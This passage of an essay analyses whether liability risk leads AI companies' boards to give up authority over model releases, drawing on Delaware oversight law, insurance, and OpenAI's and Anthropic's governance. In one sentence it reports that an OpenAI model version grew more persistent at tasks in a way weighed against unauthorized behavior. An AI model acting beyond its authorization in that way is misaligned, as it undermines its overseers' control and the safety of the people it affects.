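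Florida could have used an allegation in its complaint to support a case against the board. It alleges that Jan Leike, who led a safety research team, emailed the directors that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first and safety last. Under the second part of the *Frances T.* test, a plaintiff might argue that the directors ignored this warning, though it was less specific than the complaint in that case about one building's lights.

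But Florida presents the directors mostly as people whom Altman deceived. It alleges that in December 2022 he told them a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that when they asked for proof, they learned that some had not been approved. A former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board was not confident that it was getting honest information. Directors in that position could argue that they reasonably relied on their chief executive, at least until they had grounds to distrust him. Florida sued OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which it says sets safety policy for the whole group, but not the parent's directors.

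The lack of claims against outside directors may reflect their absence from the decisions more than any legal protection. Florida alleges that Altman overruled the safety staff on the GPT-4o launch, and it mentions no board vote. If directors had read the staff's objections and voted to launch anyway, a plaintiff could have made the same allegation against each of them. An approval right would therefore shift some of the exposure from the chief executive to the board, although a chief executive who pressed for the release would remain an obvious defendant.

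The form of authority thus affects tort claims more than most oversight claims, but mainly when a release leads to physical injury and the directors had a specific warning. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas has asked for an order requiring OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for any new model. Directors who released a model after an independent evaluator had examined its safeguards and approved it would have much better evidence that they acted reasonably than directors who had only their own executives' assurances.

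## Whether fear of liability leads boards to hold less authority

Directors of an AI developer who have read the complaints against Altman might prefer not to vote on releases. If enough directors did, the threat of liability would leave boards with less control over dangerous models, contrary to the purpose of the oversight duty. There is decent evidence that liability affects how directors behave, but almost none that they respond by giving up authority.

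### How liability could discourage boards from knowing and deciding

In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023), Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, explains why directors might avoid information. She starts from the premise that corporate crime is often profitable and costly to prevent. Directors who learn of illegal conduct have to stop it or risk personal liability, but if they never learn of it, the company keeps the profit and the directors avoid that risk. Even a board that wants to benefit stockholders therefore has a reason to remain ignorant.

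Arlen thinks the original *Caremark* decision left boards free to do this because it let them design their own reporting systems. Directors could review the company's policies and the scope of its staff training without asking which violations the compliance staff had found. An AI developer's board could similarly ask for a quarterly report on the size of the testing team and the number of tests it ran, but not the results.

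Her argument is about illegal conduct and the information boards receive, not about approval rights. It applies to releases only if directors would give up a vote to avoid the information that comes with it. That is plausible if they would then receive nothing. It is less plausible if they exchange the approval right for a notice right, because a notice can contain the same warning, and directors afraid of knowing too much would not want that either.

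Arlen also argues that if directors had to pay for every violation that came to light, they would spend too much on prevention and would resist detecting violations or reporting them to the authorities. She rejects a negligence rule too, because judges lack the information to tell whether a board did enough to prevent crime. She would keep the bad faith standard but add specific duties to obtain information about serious violations, so that the directors at risk of liability would be those who deliberately stayed ignorant.

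In *How Directors’ Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark Are Evolving*, Arlen (2023) argues that Delaware courts have moved in this direction since *Marchand*. One of her examples is *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou*, a 2020 case about a subsidiary that sold cancer drugs and was owned by the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora). AmerisourceBergen had a compliance program, its chief compliance officer reported to the board, and the board had hired a law firm to look for weaknesses. The court still let the claim go ahead, in part because the directors had not made sure they heard how the company was fixing the problems it found.

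The court called the legal risks mission-critical, although the subsidiary brought in only a small share of the parent's revenue. Arlen concludes that the court's real concern was protecting patients from injury and death. If she is right, a developer's board might have to monitor a specialized biology model closely because of the harm it could do, even if few people paid to use it.

Other scholars doubt that courts should expand the oversight duty. Bainbridge (2021), in *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight*, opposes applying it to environmental, social and governance matters, though he acknowledges that the original *Caremark* decision mentioned oversight of "business performance" as well as legal compliance. A narrower duty would reduce directors' liability risk from safety decisions, but also their incentive to get involved in those decisions.

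### How liability could push boards toward more involvement

Roy Shapira, a law professor at Reichman University, agrees that directors almost never pay damages themselves but thinks the law still influences them. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), he writes that much of this influence comes from boards planning how to avoid lawsuits. After *Marchand* and *Clovis*, law firms sent clients many memos advising boards to put compliance on the agenda and keep proper records of their discussions. In December 2019, for example, Michael Peregrine suggested on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that boards might adopt a plan of action in response to the rulings.

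Shapira also points to harms that insurance cannot cover, such as stress, embarrassment and damage to a director's reputation. These could discourage directors from voting on releases, because the news might name them as having approved a model that helped to kill someone. But directors who never asked about safety suffer these harms too, as Blue Bell's directors did.

Much of his argument depends on stockholders' growing access to internal documents. When he wrote, courts were ordering companies to hand over some directors' emails and even LinkedIn messages. Delaware's 2025 amendment to section 220 made such documents much harder for stockholders to get before suing. The amendment probably weakens the pressure he described, and it gives cautious boards more reason to keep sensitive discussions out of formal meetings.

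In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight decision since *Caremark*. He argues that the doctrine has changed how boards work even though courts rarely impose liability. In his account, directors overestimate the threat of liability and respond by monitoring more. His data come from court decisions, so they are better evidence about liability than about what happens in boardrooms.

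A good test of Shapira's prediction would compare the number of board safety committees, and the decisions they controlled, before and after *Marchand*. The evidence so far is mostly lawyers' advice and examples from individual companies. Boeing's board created a safety committee in August 2019, two months after *Marchand*, but the second 737 MAX crash that March is a more likely reason than the ruling.

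### What directors stand to lose

A director's personal risk depends on several layers of protection, each with different gaps.

| Protection | What it can cover | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exculpation clause | Damages for carelessness | Bad faith, disloyalty and outsiders' claims |
| Reimbursement by the company | Legal expenses of a director who acted in good faith | Judgments and settlements in derivative suits; a company that has run out of money |
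| Directors' and officers' insurance | Legal expenses, settlements and judgments | Losses above the policy limit; excluded claims; a company that bought too little cover |

Insurance matters most in a derivative suit. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* (Irvin, Tucker and colleagues) explains that policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and deliberate crime. The exclusion often applies only once a court has made a final decision or the director has admitted the misconduct.

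This gives directors a strong reason to settle. Suppose Larkfield has $150 million of insurance and a stockholder sues its directors for $400 million over a release they allegedly knew was illegal. If the case settles for $120 million, the insurers can pay all of it. If the directors go to trial and lose, the ruling that they knowingly broke the law could also end their insurance coverage, and Larkfield could not reimburse them. An approval vote supports a Massey claim more than any other claim, and a Massey claim is therefore also the one most likely to leave directors without insurance after a trial.

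An exclusion for AI would be a bigger problem. When Irvin and colleagues wrote, soon after AI tools came into wide commercial use, directors' policies had no standard exclusion for claims about a company's reliance on AI. Irvin and colleagues suggested that insurers might later exclude such claims or set a lower limit for them. A broad exclusion would remove only a small part of the cover for a furniture maker that uses a chatbot to answer customers, but it could remove nearly all of it for a company that sells only AI models, whether that company's board approved releases or only heard about them. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expect growing demands on boards, in areas such as cybersecurity, to produce more oversight claims and put more pressure on directors' insurance.

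Directors can also negotiate better terms with the company. According to Irvin and colleagues, a typical agreement treats directors as having acted in good faith if they relied on information from the company's officers, and it does not attribute one director's knowledge to another. They propose adding that directors may also rely on information produced partly by AI. Such a clause could be useful at a developer that uses other AI models to grade the tests in its safety reports, though it could not expand the company's powers under Delaware law.

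Outside directors have rarely had to pay damages or legal expenses themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched for cases in which outside directors of public companies had made such payments without the company or an insurer covering them, and found thirteen in twenty-five years. Most involved circumstances that good insurance should now prevent. They concluded that the risk was far lower than many directors believed, even though outside directors of WorldCom and Enron had recently paid personally to settle investors' class actions. The shorter *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* describes a similar pattern across countries with very different laws.

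Woodruff Sawyer's *Expectations for Board Oversight* gives an even lower figure for fiduciary duty suits, which include oversight claims. The insurance broker knows of only one in which independent directors paid personally, about 45 years earlier. It also warns that the cost of a derivative suit is very hard to predict.

Black and colleagues ended their search long before *Marchand*, and settlements have since become much larger. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the first Boeing case. Cencora's opioid case settled for $111 million, according to Bloomberg Law.

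Meta stockholders sought $8 billion from the company's directors and officers over the misuse of Facebook users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They alleged, among other things, that Meta's leaders had protected Zuckerberg by using company money to pay a $5 billion fine. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day, so the Blue Bell trial became the first to finish. The settlement was for $190 million, about 2.4% of the original claim, and the court approved it in 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports.

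The settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying, and DLA Piper (2025) thinks fear of testifying and of the exposure made settling more attractive. The settlement also left directors without a ruling on how far their liability extends. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*) that board members and their lawyers still did not really know what exposure they faced. This uncertainty can make directors cautious even if the average director will never pay anything.

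Many companies' insurers have paid to settle oversight claims, but Blue Bell's directors and officers went to trial without that cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). If the court ruled against them, they could have to pay for failed oversight themselves, which directors rarely do. Directors of a young AI company that has spent heavily on computing and little on insurance could end up in the same position.

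### What happened when the risk of liability changed

It is hard to learn much from comparing companies that get sued with companies that don't, because badly run companies probably attract more lawsuits. Some researchers have instead studied legal changes that raised or lowered the risk for many companies at once.

Under India's Companies Act of 2013, independent directors can be liable for a company's wrongdoing if they knew of it through board processes and consented to it, or if they did not act diligently. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021), in *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?*, found that the new liability discouraged people from serving on boards. The effect was stronger at companies that faced more litigation and regulation, were harder to monitor or offered directors weak financial incentives. Directors with relevant expertise were more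 likely to leave, which reduced company value by 1.16%.

An AI developer has several of the features that made the Indian effect stronger, since it faces heavy litigation and its products are hard for outsiders to assess. But directors in India mainly responded by leaving their boards. If the same thing happened at a developer, the board could keep its formal approval right but lose the machine learning experts who knew how to use it, which would weaken its control in practice. The comparison has limits because Delaware directors have exculpation clauses and a well-developed insurance market.

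In 1999 a US federal appeals court lowered directors' liability risk by making it much harder to bring securities class actions in the western states it covers. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* compared changes at the affected companies with changes elsewhere and found that the affected companies recruited better independent directors after the ruling, though only among certain kinds of candidates. Like the Indian study, it suggests that liability affects who is willing to serve.

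The closest evidence on how boards organize their decisions comes from directors' pay. In *Investors Bancorp* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier for stockholders to challenge stock awards that directors granted themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes a study that found Delaware companies then added independent members to their compensation committees. The new members had more degrees and professional certifications or larger networks. The effect was strongest at companies with volatile shares and high research spending, a description that fits many AI developers.

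Those boards responded to greater legal risk by strengthening the committee that made the risky decision. The researchers could not tell whether companies wanted better-qualified members to avoid lawsuits or whether less qualified people had become unwilling to join. Pay also differs from model releases, because a chief executive could easily take over approving releases, but there was no obvious person to take over setting pay. Someone other than the executives has to set executives' pay, and directors' own pay is normally a board decision too.

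Insurance does not seem to eliminate these effects. Every US company in a 2006 survey had bought directors' insurance. Yet *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) concludes that liability laws still matter, partly because directors want to avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit even if someone else pays the damages.

Researchers can also study changes in US state law by comparing companies in the affected states with companies elsewhere, before and after each change. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted universal demand laws, which require stockholders to ask the board to sue before filing a derivative suit, even when asking would be futile. In 2001 Nevada went further and made directors liable for damages only if their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

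None of these comparisons measures whether a board exchanged an approval right for a notice right. Researchers can find share prices, accounts and directors' names in public records, but companies seldom publish a full list of the decisions their boards reserve for themselves. A board could change an internal policy to let the chief executive approve model releases in its place, and the change would not appear in the public data.

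### Two ways to reduce liability and keep authority

When liability has alarmed directors, companies have mostly tried to reduce the liability. The reaction to *Van Gorkom* is the best-known example. Insurers were already raising premiums and withdrawing coverage in the mid-1980s, and the ruling showed that honest directors could face ruinous damages for a hurried decision.

When Delaware's legislature authorized exculpation clauses in 1986, the bill's official explanation said that many directors had become unwilling to serve without the usual insurance, and that its absence might deter others from making entrepreneurial decisions. This is contemporary support for the idea that fear can make boards timid, though it records what the bill's supporters believed rather than how boards behaved. Other states quickly followed, and by 2009 every state allowed some form of waiver for breaches of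 the duty of care, according to *Opting Only in* (Brown and Gopalan, 2009).

Directors kept their power to approve mergers throughout, but Delaware law requires a board to approve a merger, so Trans Union's directors could not have left the decision to Van Gorkom alone. No such law requires boards to approve the release of an AI model. The episode shows that boards and legislators will look for protection when a required decision starts to expose directors to liability, but it doesn't show whether boards would give up a decision they were free to delegate.

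Reincorporating in another state is a more recent way to reduce liability. Gregory Maffei controlled the travel company TripAdvisor and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor. Their boards decided to convert both from Delaware to Nevada corporations, and minority stockholders sued, arguing that Nevada's more lenient law would protect Maffei and the directors from future lawsuits, a personal benefit that other stockholders would not share. If so, the directors would have to prove that the move was fair.

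The Court of Chancery let the case continue, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). As Morris James (2026) explains, the court distinguished liability for directors' past conduct from liability for their possible future conduct. The stockholders had not identified any existing claim the move to Nevada would weaken or any planned transaction it would protect. The court found the benefit of Nevada law too speculative to create a conflict of interest and applied the business judgment rule.

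After *Maffei*, directors who fear future suits over model releases can propose moving the company to Nevada and expect a Delaware court to defer to them, provided they are not trying to escape a particular claim. Moving would reduce their liability for all kinds of decisions and leave them in charge of the company, whereas giving up the right to approve releases would affect only their liability for releases. They could also propose moving to Texas, whose statutes presume that directors act in good faith. Neither move would protect them from tort claims by people injured by a model.

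Delaware has responded to this competition by reducing the pressure on directors. Bloomberg Law describes the 2025 limits on stockholders' access to documents as a direct response to a rise in oversight claims and the departure of some well-known companies. This change, too, made directors harder to sue without changing their authority.

These examples show that directors have other ways to protect themselves, which weakens the claim that fear leads boards to accept less authority. But the claim could still be true, because a board can change an internal policy quickly, while moving to Nevada generally requires a stockholder vote and attracts publicity.

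### Other reasons for a board to leave releases to management

An AI company's board may have only a notice right for several reasons other than fear of liability, including the need for speed. A developer that finds a serious security flaw on a Saturday may need to release a corrected model that night, and busy outside directors cannot always meet in time. A board might reasonably keep its vote for major new models and let executives approve routine updates.

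Boards may also hold less authority because their directors lack expertise. *Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) describes a tension in every organization between giving experts the power to do their jobs and controlling how they use it. Directors who have never trained a model may think that the safety staff and executives will make better release decisions than the board would. They may then accept a right to be notified of releases rather than a right to approve them, even if they are fully insured and don't fear a lawsuit.

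The chief executive may also want to keep control over releases. A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who ask for a veto, and even a less powerful executive usually writes the first draft of the release policy and decides when the board sees it. An executive might tell directors that approving releases would expose them to lawsuits, because that sounds better than saying the board would interfere. Stated concern about liability is therefore weak evidence that liability is why a board holds less authority.

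The Federal Reserve reduced the role of banks' boards for reasons that had little to do with directors' fear of liability. Over many years, it had issued supervisory guidance telling boards to review or approve a growing list of policies and reports. It concluded that this work took up directors' time and blurred the line between the board's job and management's. In February 2021 it revised or withdrew some of that guidance and issued new guidance for the boards of large bank holding companies. The new guidance focused on core responsibilities such as setting strategy, overseeing risk and holding senior managers to account.

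A developer's board could use the same reasoning to stop approving minor updates. It would be harder to justify giving up decisions about the most dangerous models, because the Fed wanted boards to spend more time on the largest risks. The Fed's change shows that a shorter list of board decisions can make sensible use of directors' time, but because a regulator made the change, it doesn't show how boards behave when they choose the list themselves.

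If speed is the main reason boards hold less authority, we would expect them to keep control of rare, major releases and give up control of frequent ones. If lack of expertise is the main reason, we would expect boards with more technical directors to hold stronger rights. The chief executive's power is the likelier explanation if boards are weakest where a founder controls the votes.

If fear of liability leads boards to hold less authority, we would expect them to give up approval rights after a frightening ruling or the loss of insurance, and to take them back when the law becomes more protective. We would also expect frightened directors to try to avoid receiving detailed notices, since knowledge creates most of the exposure under the oversight duty. A board that gives up its vote but asks for full test results before every release is probably worried about something other than liability,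 or has received poor legal advice.

The strongest direct evidence would be board records, such as minutes, showing that directors, on the advice of the company's lawyers, exchanged an approval right for a notice right to reduce their own liability. Such advice would normally be privileged, so outsiders would seldom see it.

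## What authority over releases AI company boards hold, and why

Developers' published rules on who decides on releases are easier to check than their lawyers' private advice. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful cases because both have changed their rules several times. Both also operate through public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance a public purpose against stockholders' returns.

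### How OpenAI's board gained power over releases

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board later controlled the for-profit business that sold its models. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said executives did not tell the board in advance about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT and that the directors learned of it on Twitter, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024).

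The directors had the general powers of a Delaware board, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, which they used a year later. But they could not use those powers on a launch they did not know about. A working notice right would have given them more control. Under *Marchand*, a court would ask whether the board had any process for receiving safety information, and one surprise launch would not prove that it had none.

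In May 2024, after Altman's return, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, including Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would receive reports on models already in use. It had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, released that month. It would also approve a new safety framework with criteria for launching models, so it could influence releases without voting on each one.

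OpenAI's committee could now, "along with the full board", delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI did not specify who decides when a concern has been addressed, or whether the committee can act without the rest of the board. If the committee can hold a model back until its own members are satisfied, it effectively has a veto.

OpenAI's executives kept authority over ordinary decisions. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The group also advises leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

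### The terms recorded by the attorneys general

In 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's terms, which include:

- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board.
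- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair is not a director of the new corporation but can attend all its board and committee meetings, and receives the safety information its directors get.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
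- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

A power to halt a release is a veto right, which is weaker than the approval right described in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit and the corporation were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice.

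If the committee failed to meet before a launch, only an approval right would stop the release. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether each launch needs the committee's approval or only the company's general safety processes do. It also doesn't expressly give the committee a right to reverse a release, though the power to require safety measures might extend to a model already on sale.

Kolter described the power more modestly in an interview with the Associated Press. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports him saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" and that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had. A request is weaker than an order, but both sets of regulators' terms include the power to halt a release, and they are more formal than an interview. The committee therefore appears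 to hold at least a veto.

Some critics doubted that the formal powers would change much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, but that nobody yet knew whether they would.

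### Who could sue OpenAI's committee

In September 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of the public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the corporation.

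This structure places the power to stop a release outside the company whose stockholders would lose money. A nonprofit has no stockholders to bring a derivative suit. Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and so could act if the committee's members knowingly neglected their duties. The California memorandum recognizes that the nonprofit's directors owe duties of loyalty and care.

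Stockholders in OpenAI Group would have a harder case against a committee member who sits only on the nonprofit's board, because they would first have to show that this person owed duties to the corporation. When a charter reassigns authority, the duties that come with it move too. But the memorandum provides for the committee's approval right by contract, so it is uncertain whether a court would find that the duties moved.

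Directors who sit on both boards have less protection. If they read an alarming test result as committee members, a stockholder could argue that they also knew of it as directors of OpenAI Group. They could then face an oversight claim for letting the corporation release the model. OpenAI agreed to give these directors yearly training on their duties on each board.

The mission-only rule could also make approvals riskier for directors. At most companies, revenue is a proper reason for taking a lawful risk, but OpenAI Group's charter forbids directors to consider it in a safety decision. Suppose the minutes show that they approved a model with a known safety problem to meet a revenue target. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence of bad faith if the directors understood the rule and ignored it.

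### The models OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI has held back models, but public evidence doesn't show that the committee ordered it to. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company attributed the slowdown to the Preparedness Framework, which required suitable safeguards first. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. It had delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and now thought them good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path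 to Astra* (2026) explains these decisions in detail but does not mention the board committee.

Four weeks later OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont describes the decision as a delay prompted by researchers' concerns, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the version at all.

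The committee may have taken part privately in either decision, but both decisions are consistent with a system in which executives decide first and the committee can intervene if it disagrees. Its power would be tested if executives wanted to launch a model and the committee did not.

These delays could still help OpenAI's directors in court, as production delays helped Boeing's directors, especially if board papers showed that OpenAI's directors had received and discussed the test results.

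### What Anthropic's board approves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sets the company's rules on severe risks and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Under version 2, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions on whether a model's safeguards were adequate for release. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision with the board before acting on it. The board therefore had a right to be notified early enough for directors to use their general power to intervene.

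Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite, added an approval right. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that assess both the overall risk from AI and the marginal risk that its own models add. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

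Suppose competitors already sell models that give dangerous help with computer viruses, and a new Anthropic model would give about as much. Anthropic might consider the total danger too high but conclude that its own release would add little to it. Executives could not decide on their own to release the model for that reason.

The approval right thus covers some of the decisions that would be hardest to defend after a disaster. If the company released a model after reporting that its overall risk was unacceptable, a plaintiff could quote that report. In a derivative suit, the directors could reply that they had weighed a lawful risk with full information. A person injured in California could still try to show under *Frances T.* that the decision was clearly unreasonable, and the directors' votes would connect them to it.

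Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the policy has also allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and has required the company to brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic's published summary of these changes does not specify who decides on an ordinary release. Version 3.1 confirmed that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require a pause.

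The table classifies the arrangements at the two companies by what the board, or the committee acting for it, could do about a release.

| Company and period | Closest form | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2022 | None in practice | Whether executives had any duty to tell the board about launches |
| OpenAI, May to September 2024 | Notice right, with a power to advise | Whether the committee had to review every major model |
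| OpenAI, from September 2024 | Delay right | Who decides when a safety concern has been addressed |
| OpenAI, from October 2025 | Veto right, possibly an approval right | Whether each release needs the committee's approval |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Notice right before release | How much time the board had to respond |
| Anthropic, version 3, decisions based partly on marginal risk | Approval right | How often Anthropic relies on marginal risk |
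| Anthropic, version 3, other releases | Probably a notice right | Who makes the final decision |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta develops its models alongside its social networks. A stockholder suing over a release would therefore be suing directors who oversee a much larger business, in which a model launch may be one of many important decisions. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned internal governance bodies to decide whether safeguards were adequate for a release. The bodies it named were company councils and did not include Alphabet's board. Alphabet's directors kept their general power over the company, but the framework gave them no specific right to approve a model.

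At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold most of the votes, so a director who used a formal veto against their wishes might soon lose their seat. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada corporation. Nevada law is more lenient than Delaware's, so xAI's directors would have faced less risk of liability for approving a release, whatever form the board's authority took.

### How public benefit corporation law protects directors

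Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

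Directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule, but it lets directors openly weigh harm to strangers against profit. Under the statute, if directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance properly is also not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Such a clause can therefore protect these directors from damages even if they balanced badly.

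Section 365 gives people affected by the company's conduct no right to sue its directors for giving safety too little weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the corporate form lets directors consider the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders.

Section 367 also limits stockholder suits. To enforce the balancing requirement, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own at least the smaller of 2% of its shares or $2 million worth. They must also meet the other conditions for a derivative suit, including the demand requirement.

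If Larkfield were an unlisted public benefit corporation worth $50 billion, plaintiffs would need to own $1 billion of its shares. After a stock market listing, they would need only $2 million, which a pension fund could easily own but most individual investors could not. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made such a suit possible for many more investors.

These protections concern the balance between profit and other interests. They should not protect directors who knowingly approve an illegal release, because section 365 does not give them the choice to break the law. An oversight claim that directors ignored warnings of illegality would probably also fall outside section 367, so a plaintiff with a single share could bring it if the other conditions were met. Section 365 also does not protect directors from a tort claim by an injured user, because it concerns only the duties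 they owe as directors.

### A suit over a launch the board refused

Stockholders may also sue a board that uses an approval right or a veto to block a release. Suppose Larkfield's directors refuse to release the payment agent after it fails 3 of 100 trials. The next month, a competitor launches a similar product and wins contracts worth $400 million that Larkfield had expected to win. No thefts occur, and a stockholder sues the directors for the lost business.

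The stockholder would have a weak case even if Larkfield were an ordinary corporation. The business judgment rule would normally protect the refusal, and the exculpation clause would cover a careless mistake such as misreading the test report. The directors could also argue that refunds and lost trust from an unsafe product would have outweighed its earnings. A Massey claim would be unavailable because declining to sell a product seldom breaks the law. The stockholder would also have to prove how much the agent would have earned, which is difficult for a product that nobody has sold.

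Directors of an ordinary corporation could weaken their defense by admitting that they had not acted for stockholders at all. In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified advertising company Craigslist, the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense that the company's controllers had adopted to protect its community culture. Chancellor Chandler held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that openly sought not to maximize the corporation's economic value for stockholders. Larkfield's directors could face a similar argument if they recorded that the launch would have been best for stockholders in every way, but that they refused it to protect people outside the company.

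Directors of a public benefit corporation largely avoid this problem because they can lawfully give that reason. A reader commenting on the online essay *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* goes further, arguing that Anthropic's board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if the directors expected a massive loss of stockholder value, provided they had considered stockholders' interests through a reasonable process. The comment is not legal authority, but its argument fits the text of section 365.

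OpenAI Group's directors have the most direct defense, because a rule bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. A stockholder might challenge the rule itself, because section 365 requires directors to balance interests and the rule allows them to consider only one. The California memorandum bases the rule on section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. Whether section 141(a) lets a charter override the balancing requirement appears to be untested.

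| Type of company | Best reason for refusing a launch | How the defense could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | An unsafe release would eventually hurt the company | Directors admit that they disregarded stockholders' interests |
| Public benefit corporation | The danger to others outweighs the lost revenue | Directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest |
| OpenAI Group PBC | The mission requires it, and directors may not count the lost revenue | The refusal was not really about safety or security |

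Any of these boards is most vulnerable when a director has a conflict of interest. If a Larkfield director who voted against the launch owned a large stake in the competitor, the stockholder could plead disloyalty, which an exculpation clause does not cover. Directors who hold a veto therefore have good reason to disclose such interests and leave the decision to others.

Directors therefore face less legal risk from refusing a launch than from approving one. A refusal may cost the company a lot of money, but it is rarely evidence of bad faith, whereas approving an illegal release can be. Directors who think only about their personal liability would have more reason to use an approval right cautiously than to give it up, though they might still prefer not to decide at all.

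Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public purpose. Investors would find it harder to replace the directors. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's IPO filing, the Trust elects a majority of the board, and a company of the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. At OpenAI Group, only the nonprofit can appoint directors.

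### The reasons companies give

The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said OpenAI's terms were meant to ensure that investors' interests did not dilute the nonprofit's public safety mission. OpenAI said its September 2024 changes resulted from a 90-day review by the committee, which had recommended independent governance of safety. Anthropic created its Trust to give directors an incentive to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions could have effects far beyond the company.

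Directors' personal liability does not appear in any of these explanations, in the California memorandum, or in Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy. The memorandum discusses directors' legal duties as a way to keep them loyal to the mission, not to limit their exposure to lawsuits. Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch suggests that executives left the directors out, not that the directors had asked to stay uninformed.

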